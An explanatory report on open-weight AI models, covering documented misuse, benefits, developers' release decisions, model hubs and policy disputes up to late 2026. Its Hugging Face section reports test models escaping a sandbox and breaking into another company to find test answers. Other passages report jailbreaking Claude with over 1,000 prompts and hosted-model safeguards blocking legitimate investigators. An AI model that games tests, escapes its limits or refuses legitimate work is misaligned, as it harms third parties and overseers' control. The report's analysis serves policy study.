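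The local models attacked as instructed, but they made many mistakes, produced more output than one person could check, and were short of computing power. They skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their assignment. Even so, Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services, and the theft of medical and personal data. The operator could not have continued in this way if every capable model had been closed and well guarded, so at least part of this harm is marginal, as Kapoor and colleagues use the term.

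People have done at least as much recorded damage with closed models. In early 2026, hackers used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including records of 195 million identities. Claude refused at first, and the group sent more than 1,000 prompts to get past its safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026). Anthropic later banned the accounts. ThreatDown (2026), a security company, found that most products in the "criminal AI" market are either frauds or mainstream models that have been resold or wrapped in a jailbreak. Models custom-trained by criminals are extremely rare.

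How investigators find these cases also affects which models appear in them. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, studied prompt logs that hackers had left exposed, mostly from cloud tools such as Claude Code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes that study, and as expected from such logs, the hackers in it had used mostly closed models. When a model refused one hacker's task, though, the hacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed it. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* explains that CrowdStrike could identify the models four other groups used only because all four had left their systems open on the web. A careful criminal with a private copy leaves no provider's log and no open server, so the recorded cases are a minimum, and nobody has a sound way to estimate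 how many are missing.

People who run models at home can also become victims. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an automated attack program that reached the decoy. The program looks for other people's models and uses them to plan break-ins. The owner pays for the electricity and computing, and the attacker has no account that a provider could ban. Some programs for hosting models accept connections from anywhere unless the owner changes the settings, so hobbyists should check that their servers are closed to the internet.

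### Biological weapons

The marginal risk argument is harder to apply to biological weapons because there are so few events to count. The threat is that a model would help someone make and spread a dangerous agent when they could not have done so without it. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that much of the information needed was already online and that lack of information might not be the main obstacle. They cited trials by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and OpenAI, neither of which found that a language model gave people significantly more help than the internet alone.

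OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half with doctorates in biology and half students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial tested a model from 2023 and assessed written plans rather than laboratory work. By 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its products as a high biological risk, so the trial cannot show that current open-weight models are harmless.

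The best-known recent warning came from Anthropic, which found that some people were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. According to CBS News, Anthropic could discover this partly because it oversees the system on which Claude runs. If the same people had used a model on their own computers, there would typically have been no way to know, as The Counterfactual's biosecurity explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* points out.

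An attack, an arrest or a suspicious order for materials would still leave evidence, and police could examine a seized computer. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against the idea that open-weight models already enable many serious attempts. We can infer little from it about preparation that has not gone that far, and almost nothing about future models.

### Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

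The case for a large marginal risk is strongest for open-weight image generators. Stable Diffusion, published in 2022, is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and people have adapted it and similar models to depict particular individuals.

Abusers could alter photographs before open models existed. Kapoor and colleagues mention an earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open generators made it much easier for people without editing skills to produce convincing images of chosen people. The researchers cite several incidents from 2023 in which people used open models to do this, and conclude that the added risk is considerable. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically withdraw them. Websites can still remove the images, and authorities can act against models made specifically for abuse. In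 January 2026 a British minister said that possessing, supplying or modifying a model made to produce child abuse images would soon be a crime, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports that the charity counted 3,440 videos, up from 13 the year before. More than half of the videos fell into the category for the most severe abuse. Many show real children whom the charity's analysts could recognise, so a synthetic video can harm a child who was never filmed being abused, or one whose earlier abuse is already on record.

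These totals include material made with any AI model, open or closed, and an image rarely shows which model produced it. Video generators also improved rapidly in 2025, so we cannot attribute the increase to open weights alone. People cause this harm with closed models too. In January 2026 they used Grok, xAI's closed model, to make large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women on the social network X. After an outcry, xAI restricted the feature, which a publisher could not have done for a model that people had already downloaded.

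Police figures do not count offences involving open models separately either. In Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, Britain's National Crime Agency says police make nearly 1,000 arrests a month for online child sexual abuse, a total that includes offences without AI. The agency says policing alone cannot deal with AI-made material and wants companies to stop the harm at its source, but it is too late to do that for open image generators already in circulation.

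### What people have gained from open weights

As with harms, a good use of an open-weight model is a marginal benefit only if a closed service could not have done the job as well.

Privacy easily passes that test. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own computers without sending its records to another company, which matters where law or confidentiality restricts the transfer of data. Providers of closed models can promise not to keep what customers send, but customers have to trust them.

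Open-weight models are also cheap for what they do. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), reports in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that they handled about a third of the world's AI use in July 2026 and earned about 4% of the revenue. If those shares are right, closed models earn about twelve times as much for each unit of use. Some of that difference pays for better models, and people who run a model at home pay for hardware and electricity instead. Mozilla adds that costs have fallen by up to 50 times in three years, but that is the largest drop rather than a typical one.

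Much safety research is possible only with access to a model's weights. Researchers must read or change them to trace how a model represents a subject or to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. The experiments on data filtering and tamper resistance all required this access. Social scientists sometimes need a model without safety filters, for example to imitate abusive posts in a simulated online community. Kapoor and colleagues stress that weights are not enough for every study. Researchers also need the training text to find out whether a model's prejudice came from it.

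A fixed copy also lets other scientists repeat an experiment. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model used in many published studies, although it later kept Codex available to researchers. A downloaded model does not change or disappear when its developer stops supporting it. This also protects a small business that has built its work around how one model behaves.

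Open weights let local people adapt models to languages that large companies have little commercial reason to serve. In 2023, Kunat Pipatanakul and colleagues in Thailand adapted the French model Mistral 7B to Thai. Their model, Typhoon, performed about as well in Thai as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and needed far fewer tokens to represent the same Thai text, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. Closed models have since improved in many languages, so this advantage has probably shrunk for widely spoken languages such as Thai, but it is likely to last longer for languages with small markets, such as te reo Māori.

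### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, carrying out the attack from start to finish, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* of July 16. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it published the disclosure, but OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had carried out the attack.

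OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking problems, and had reduced their refusals for the test. Their only internet access was supposed to be through a tool for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that tool, used it to escape, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into it to look for them. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes two days of exploration, a quiet day and a last day of intense activity. The models took parts of three sets of solutions, which belonged to a different test.

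Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise. To work out what the attacker had done, the company had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, too many for any team to read quickly by hand. The events came from many short-lived programs, and many were decoys.

Hugging Face's staff first sent the log to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, left the company.

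Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to tell the story this way. But OpenAI, which sells closed models, confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and was already reconstructing it with open models when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

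Closed providers can also address this problem by giving approved security teams more freedom. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme for such teams after the incident, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Joining earlier could have prevented the delay, but the log would still have left the company. A small firm that has never heard of the programme also cannot join in the middle of an attack.

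A reader commenting on Hugging Face's account asked whether a small organisation could do the same, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four DGX Sparks. That is plausible, since the four machines together have 512 GB of memory and a 4-bit copy of the model should take about 400 GB. They cost about $25,000 in total in mid-2026, which a medium-sized company could afford but most hobbyists could not.

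Cisco Talos says that safeguards increasingly block legitimate defensive work, a problem it calls a "safety penalty". Its study of hackers' logs found that the same kind of safeguards gave little protection against people who lied about their purpose. Safeguards on hosted models can therefore hinder honest investigators more than intruders who lie, at least until providers get better at checking who their customers are.

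### Whether criminals would get models anyway

Krikorian makes Mozilla's case against restricting open weights. A company can cut off access to a closed model, but that affects only its own customers, and Krikorian argues that the people Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries about were never customers. Most of the companies that publish leading weights are outside the US government's reach. Many open models already run on people's laptops and cannot be shut off centrally.

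The last point is correct, but the claim about customers is wrong. The Mexican data thieves were customers of Anthropic and OpenAI, and so were many of the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos studied. Refusals and bans did not stop all of them, but they did push the operator in Taiwan towards models that worked less well, which probably reduced the number of victims.

The argument is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to automate much of a break-in, and says that Qwen 3.6 running on the attacker's own machine would now work as well. Withholding another model of that strength would achieve little. For an ability that no open-weight model yet has, the argument depends on another developer soon releasing a model that has it. Only a handful of companies can train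 such models, so each company's decision may affect how soon criminals get the ability, even if it doesn't affect whether they get it.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The companies that signed a July 2026 industry letter argued that open models help defenders. Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to expect this in software: a defender has better access to its own systems than an attacker does, so it can search them for flaws first and watch them for break-ins. Hugging Face's investigation and Semgrep's cheap search for flaws with GLM-5.2 are real examples.

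Amodei replied that in some fields, attackers seem at least as likely as defenders to benefit more. In a statement from Anthropic, he imagines a model that helps somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. A vaccine or another defence would take years to develop and distribute, and giving defenders the same model would not remove that delay. Sexual images are a simpler case, because a victim gains nothing from having the same image generator as the abuser.

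Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, one of the letter's leading supporters, sells the processors that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei says his company has never sought a ban, that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good, and that testing before release should determine whether a model is too risky. That position leaves open who would set the threshold for risk.

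In hacking, whether open models do more harm or good also depends on how quickly people install fixes, so a large company with security staff is more likely to benefit than a small charity with an old website.

### Whether a lag gives time to prepare

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, takes a neutral position on open weights in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months. If closed models turn out to be safe and open ones dangerous, people will have those months to notice the danger, plan for it and use the better models for defence.

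A six-month lag leaves enough time to fix many software flaws but not to develop and distribute most vaccines. It also doesn't protect against crimes that require only an old model. CrowdStrike found that the four groups it studied nearly always used older versions, partly to save money.

Alexander also argues that governments are seldom willing to prepare for a disaster but react strongly once a small one has happened. He therefore recommends early action only against dangers that might come without warning, such as a hostile superintelligent AI hiding its plans. Criminals with open-weight models would give plenty of warning, he argues, because hackers might do billions of dollars of damage and governments would then step in long before the internet collapsed.

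He makes the same argument about biological attacks. Among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list, the median number of deaths is zero. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that even an attack that killed two people would cause a panic and a ban.

Alexander also raises the best objection to his own argument, which is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the short period between a small increase in danger and an enormous one. He thinks AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking would in any case alarm governments first. But a wave of hacking would not necessarily lead them to restrict models for their biological abilities.

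A ban after the first disaster would also leave copies of the models on people's computers. It could stop new releases and make hosts remove old ones, but that would be enough only if the remaining copies couldn't cause a worse disaster than the first. Alexander's plan is therefore fairly safe for hacking, where damage tends to grow in steps, and much riskier for biology, where a single successful attack could do very great harm.

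### Whether open weights prevent concentrated power

Supporters of open weights also worry about who will control AI if only a few companies can run it. In *Meet the open source ‘rebel alliance’ that could break Big Tech’s grip* (2026), Mozilla's president, Surman, calls control of the infrastructure one of the questions that matter most. Alexander compares the choice to one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", since a downloaded model is the only kind a user can really own. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, thinks restrictions on open models would currently do more harm to innovation and liberty than the models do to security.

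People who run a model themselves can also decide how it should behave. A company that keeps its model's weights closed makes that decision for all its customers, so millions of people may get the same answers and the same mistakes. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* argues that open weights let a university or public body avoid depending on one supplier.

The strongest reply is that published weights spread the use of AI much more than its production. Nearly everyone starts from models that a few large companies chose to train, and those companies can stop publishing whenever they like. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce the concentration of power among the makers of chips and computing services. The memory shortage has worsened hobbyists' dependence on these suppliers.

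Krikorian partly agrees. He thinks power is moving from the model to the software around it, which controls what the model can remember, see and do. He compares this shift to tractors that owners could not repair because the manufacturer controlled the software. A person who runs open weights inside one company's closed software may be no freer to leave than that company's other customers. Krikorian therefore advises developers to store their data in portable formats and keep a second model ready.

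Amodei's main fear is also concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments. Open weights would not prevent a state from training a powerful model in secret and using it for surveillance or war. They might help other countries keep up with such a state, or help the state itself by giving it a free starting point. Which effect is larger depends on how far behind the state's own laboratories are.

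### Whether it matters that release is permanent

Everyone in this debate accepts that a developer cannot recall published weights. Critics give this as their main reason for treating release differently from other business decisions. A company that wrongly holds back a safe model can still publish it later, but once it has published a dangerous one, it can only warn people and hope that few misuse it.

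Delaying a model's release also does harm. A security team may miss flaws that the model would have found, and a hospital may keep sending records to an outside company. A later release cannot undo these losses. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish a model, partly because it leaves these losses out.

An old model usually becomes less dangerous as newer tools overtake it and defences improve. Llama 2 is still available, but nobody now treats its hacking ability as a serious threat. People can still use image generators from the same period to make abusive images, however, because victims have gained no defence that makes those models useless. The fact that a released model cannot be withdrawn therefore matters most when the model keeps helping people do irreparable harm, such as making an abusive image of a real child or producing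 a pathogen. The case for testing before release is much stronger for those abilities than for ordinary programming or translation.

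## How developers decide whether and how to release

Before a developer releases a model, it decides who may use it, on what terms, and whether anyone outside the company may hold a copy of the weights. Most companies make these decisions themselves, weighing safety alongside revenue, computing capacity and what their rivals have already published.

### Forms of release

In 2023 the researcher Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. The table lists the main steps and what the developer can still do at each.

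| Form of release | Example | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | A laboratory's unreleased model | Everything |
| Hosted, for approved users | Claude Mythos Preview | Who uses the model, and how |
| Hosted, for the public | GPT-6.2 Astra | Filters, logs, bans, prices, updates and withdrawal |
| Weights for approved researchers | Meta's first LLaMA models | Who receives the first copies |
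| Weights under a restrictive licence | Kimi K3, Amazon Ergo | Commercial terms, for companies it can identify |
| Weights under a free licence | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss | Little beyond a copyright notice |
| Weights, data and code | The Swiss consortium's model | No more than under a free licence |

A developer loses the most control when the weights leave its servers. A restrictive licence can protect the developer's income, but it does much less to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, yet people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes.

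Once a developer has released a model's weights, publishing the training data and code too makes little difference to misuse, because the weights are enough to run or alter the model. The risks to the developer are mainly commercial and legal, because rivals can see how it trained the model and copyright holders can check whether it used their work.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had already published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

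GPT-3, released in June 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI offered it only as a hosted service. The company said it did so because sales would pay for research, few outsiders could run such a large model, and it could cut off customers who misused it.

Meta tried a partial release in February 2023, sending the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Vetting applicants limits access only if every recipient keeps the files private. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed commercial use, except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

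In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the files if they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also expressly allowed them to train other models on R1's answers. In August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It had postponed the release twice, the second time to run more safety tests.

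### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. It was the only company selling the model for those eleven days, but it could not meet demand. It stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

The delay also gave governments time to test the model before anyone could download it. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on July 23, four days before the weights came out. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after that model's weights were released.

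The test of K3 covered only hacking. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the agencies could run, so they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking skill on a single benchmark. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks, but the results had no visible effect on the release. Moonshot published the weights on the date it had already promised.

Moonshot AI's licence deals mostly with resale. Users must obey the law, but the licence lists no forbidden purposes. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT licence plus a rule that very large businesses must display the model's name. The K3 licence added a separate agreement for large companies that sell access to the model (Willison, 2026).

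The $20 million threshold for that agreement counts a company's total revenue, including its affiliates', so a cloud provider with $50 million in revenue would need the agreement even if it earned only $10,000 from K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. But a bank of any size may run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot.

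People who rent a Kimi model can face stricter rules than people who download one. Databricks, an American data company, bans customers of its hosted Kimi models from using the output to build competing AI systems, but the Kimi K3 licence has no such ban.

### Meta's return to open weights

Meta has changed course twice on open weights. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open-source AI was necessary for a good future. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 he was warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, and in April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. On August 10 it released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralised control of AI worried him more than any of the specific risks others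 were discussing.

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and a compressed copy fits on a 24 GB graphics card. In the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rates the model's risk as "moderate or lower" in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of human control. Meta tested Glimmer for chemical and biological weapons risk. It inferred the other two ratings because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings.

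On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Glimmer scored 37% and Kimi K3 scored 48%. Their scores on questions about laboratory procedures were much closer, at 80.2% and 81.9%. Meta concluded that Glimmer was less capable than larger open-weight models and therefore unlikely to enable new threats. This is a marginal risk argument, which considers how much risk a model adds to that from models already available. Moonshot had made that argument easier to make by publishing K3 two weeks earlier.

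Meta published the much larger Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on October 15. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*, Meta gave this version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside guardrails. Much depends on this training, because a downloaded copy runs without the safeguards of a hosted service. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* had rated an earlier, closed model in the family as high risk before safeguards. The newspaper reports no test of whether the extra training survives fine-tuning, and published experiments on other models give little reason to expect it would.

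By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

### Amazon Ergo, and why companies give models away

Amazon's licence for Ergo has a $20 million rule like Moonshot's, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. Unlike Moonshot, Amazon has an acceptable use policy.

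Amazon describes Ergo as a first step towards safe frontier AI, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo* (2026). Mediasat and Business Standard report launch results for programming, office work, speed and cost, but not for biological or hacking risks. Amazon may still have tested for these risks, since a framework it published in February 2025 commits it to checking its most capable models for them before deployment.

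Amazon can profit from a free model because it sells the computing power the model needs. Customers can run Ergo on Amazon's cloud service, where the model also demonstrates the company's Trainium chips. Amazon plans to sell those chips to outside customers from late 2027.

Moonshot has too little computing power of its own. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing K3 would let the model spread through other companies' data centres while Moonshot continued to sell subscriptions. The licence lets Moonshot seek a share of what large companies that host the model earn.

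Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it loses less than its rivals if the price of AI falls. Its free Llama models had put competitors under financial pressure by 2024, according to Time. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta's return to open weights was also an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

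OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their models. If they published their best weights, other hosts could sell the same models without paying to train them, and competition would push prices towards the cost of running them. Both companies therefore have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep weights private. Outsiders can seldom tell which kind of reason decided a particular release, so rules a company published in advance are more informative than its explanations afterwards.

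### When companies say they would withhold weights

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* applies to open and closed releases. Meta starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as small groups with little skill making known biological weapons. It tests a model, usually before adding safeguards, to judge whether the model could "substantially contribute" to any of these outcomes. If so, Meta rates the model high risk and may deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

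Meta judges that risk based on how it plans to deploy the model. It could therefore approve running a model on its own servers, with filters and monitoring, but refuse to publish its weights. It also says it would update its risk report when a closed model becomes open.

The framework leaves Meta a good deal of discretion. The executive in charge of its AI work, or a director who reports to that executive, approves each deployment. Axios reports that Zuckerberg has promised that an independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether Meta meets them. Meta has softened the framework's wording. In an earlier version, Meta said it would "stop development" of a model whose critical risk it could not reduce. It now says it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

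Meta decided that its framework did not formally cover Muse Glimmer because the model was generally less capable than Muse Spark, and assessed it only as a precaution. This leaves another gap, because if Meta always compares open models with its best closed one, it could release increasingly powerful models that the framework doesn't cover.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own frameworks, which set levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections, including security measures to prevent theft of the weights. Publishing the weights would defeat those measures, so a model that reaches such a level is in practice unsuitable for publication.

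Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI checked that even an altered version stayed below its "High" capability level. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, says that whether a particular open release is too risky should be judged by testing.

The Chinese developers have been less specific about when they would withhold weights. Z.ai helped to write a risk management framework and delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. The delay shows that Z.ai will postpone a release, but not what would make it cancel one. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in the journal *Nature* eight months after releasing the weights, and acknowledged in the paper that fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears to have published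 a level of danger at which it would withhold weights.

### What model hubs allow

After a developer publishes a model, hubs decide which versions of it are easy to find. Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual material that involves children or was made without the consent of the people shown, and content that promotes dangerous activities such as weapons development. The policy does not ban a model simply for refusing fewer requests than the original, and people openly offer "uncensored" derivatives on the site.

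This policy is easier to apply to a model with an obvious harmful purpose than to a general one. A moderator can recognize an image model made to undress a particular actress. But a criminal, a novelist or a security tester might use an unrestricted language model, and its files look the same whoever uses it.

Hugging Face has occasionally gone further. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board and then used to post thousands of messages there. Hugging Face also lets uploaders require people to identify themselves and wait for approval before downloading a model. But anyone who gets approval can upload a copy elsewhere without those requirements.

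When one hub bans a type of model, users can also move those models to another hub. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Hubs probably have the most influence over very large models, since few other websites will host the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 for free. But if Hugging Face deleted K3, the companies that run it for customers would still have their own copies.

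### Tiered release

Several researchers want access to depend on how dangerous a model is. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under the marginal risk argument, critics must show that a release would increase risk.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers. Models for learning would be deliberately limited in ability, and anyone could download them. Models for research and business would have more controls, such as registration and identity checks, as their abilities increased. Frontier models would not be downloadable, and only vetted organisations could use them. Their activity would be logged.

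An assessor would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The strictest tier indicated by any rating would apply. A model that is weak in biology but can run a long cyberattack by itself would therefore count as a frontier model.

The rule could restrict far more than the most dangerous models. Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in the frontier tier. Meta designed Muse Glimmer for autonomous tasks on home computers, so the rule, read literally, would ban the release of its weights, even though Meta found it weaker than models that anyone can already download. Assessors also cannot know how much autonomy an open-weight model will have, because whoever downloads it chooses the software around it.

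Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to assign the tiers, using criteria from an international standards body. They compare this body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical rules for the internet. Companies follow those rules largely because their products would otherwise not work with everyone else's. A developer that ignored an access tier would not have that problem, and doing so might attract more users to its model.

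### Opening older models on a schedule

A developer could instead keep each new model closed for a fixed period and then publish its weights. In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, and Elon Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Meta similarly opened a Muse Spark model after launching the more advanced Muse Wonder.

A long delay would make most releases fairly safe but also less useful. If a company released every model's weights twelve months after launch, the public would probably have had open models at least as good for seven months or more, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on general tests within two to five months. The older weights would still be valuable to researchers studying a model that millions of people had used, and to businesses that had built their work around it. The company would also have a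 year of records of how people had tried to misuse the model.

Some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could outlast any fixed delay. A sensible schedule would therefore set an earliest release date and also require the model to pass a safety test.

If one developer refused to follow such a schedule, the others could still follow it, and the public would lose access only to that company's old models. A company might refuse because old weights can reveal design choices it still uses and let rivals distil the model more effectively, or because it is still selling the model.

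### Shared thresholds, and the developer who declines

*Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Shared thresholds are meant to prevent this by having developers agree on which abilities rule out publication.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

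Government institutes could judge more independently. AISI and CAISI published useful results on Kimi K3 within a week, although a full assessment would take longer and should include versions altered for misuse. The institutes could also draw on their tests of closed models. In 2024 NTIA, a US agency that advises on communications policy, proposed testing closed models that are ahead of open ones for early signs of what open models will be able to do. Open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, so the institutes would have that long to agree on a threshold before an open-weight model reached it.

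Some companies have planned for the possibility that others won't cooperate. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said that year that its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under these clauses, one company's refusal to adopt safeguards could weaken the others' commitments.

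Zuckerberg objects to government measures that would slow releases. In the essay that Axios describes, he argued that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones get ahead. A threshold that applied only to American companies would leave Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai free to release their models.

The gap of about three months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, the two strongest open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, gives a rough idea of how much difference one developer can make by withholding a model. If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model at the start of December would have been about three months further behind the frontier. Amazon would not have changed that distance by withholding Ergo, because K3.1 Pro was the stronger model.

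## What governments require, and where rules can still take hold

As of December 2026, no general law in the United States, the European Union, Britain or China forbids a private person from running an open-weight language model at home. Most existing and proposed rules apply to developers, who control every copy of a model until they publish the weights. After that, a government can still pressure the model hubs, hosting companies and hardware sellers that most users rely on. It can also punish people who commit crimes with a model and help likely victims protect themselves.

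### Two disputes that are often run together

Some politicians fear that criminals will use open-weight models to break into networks or make pathogens, and an American model would serve those criminals as well as a Chinese one. Others fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, which would be a problem even if the models were harmless.

Both arguments appear in a November 20 report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. They spent seven months looking at how three American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models for customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen compare these models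 to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

The chairmen cite GLM-5.3's hacking results and a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn as evidence of dangerous capability. The attacker in the break-ins reportedly used a Chinese security-testing tool with a DeepSeek model.

Their 12 recommendations mostly address dependence on China. They would ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also call for a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A good American model would make companies less dependent on China,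 but criminals could download it too.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, likes the idea of an American programme but finds the report vague about the security risks of Chinese models. The report's warning that ordinary tests may miss problems applies to any AI system. The commercial evidence is firmer. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

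The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over other countries and spreads the party's ideology, along with security flaws, even if Beijing takes no further action. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. But a company that has downloaded a model is less exposed than one that depends on a foreign supplier for parts, because its copy keeps working whatever Beijing decides, though it could lose access to the next version.

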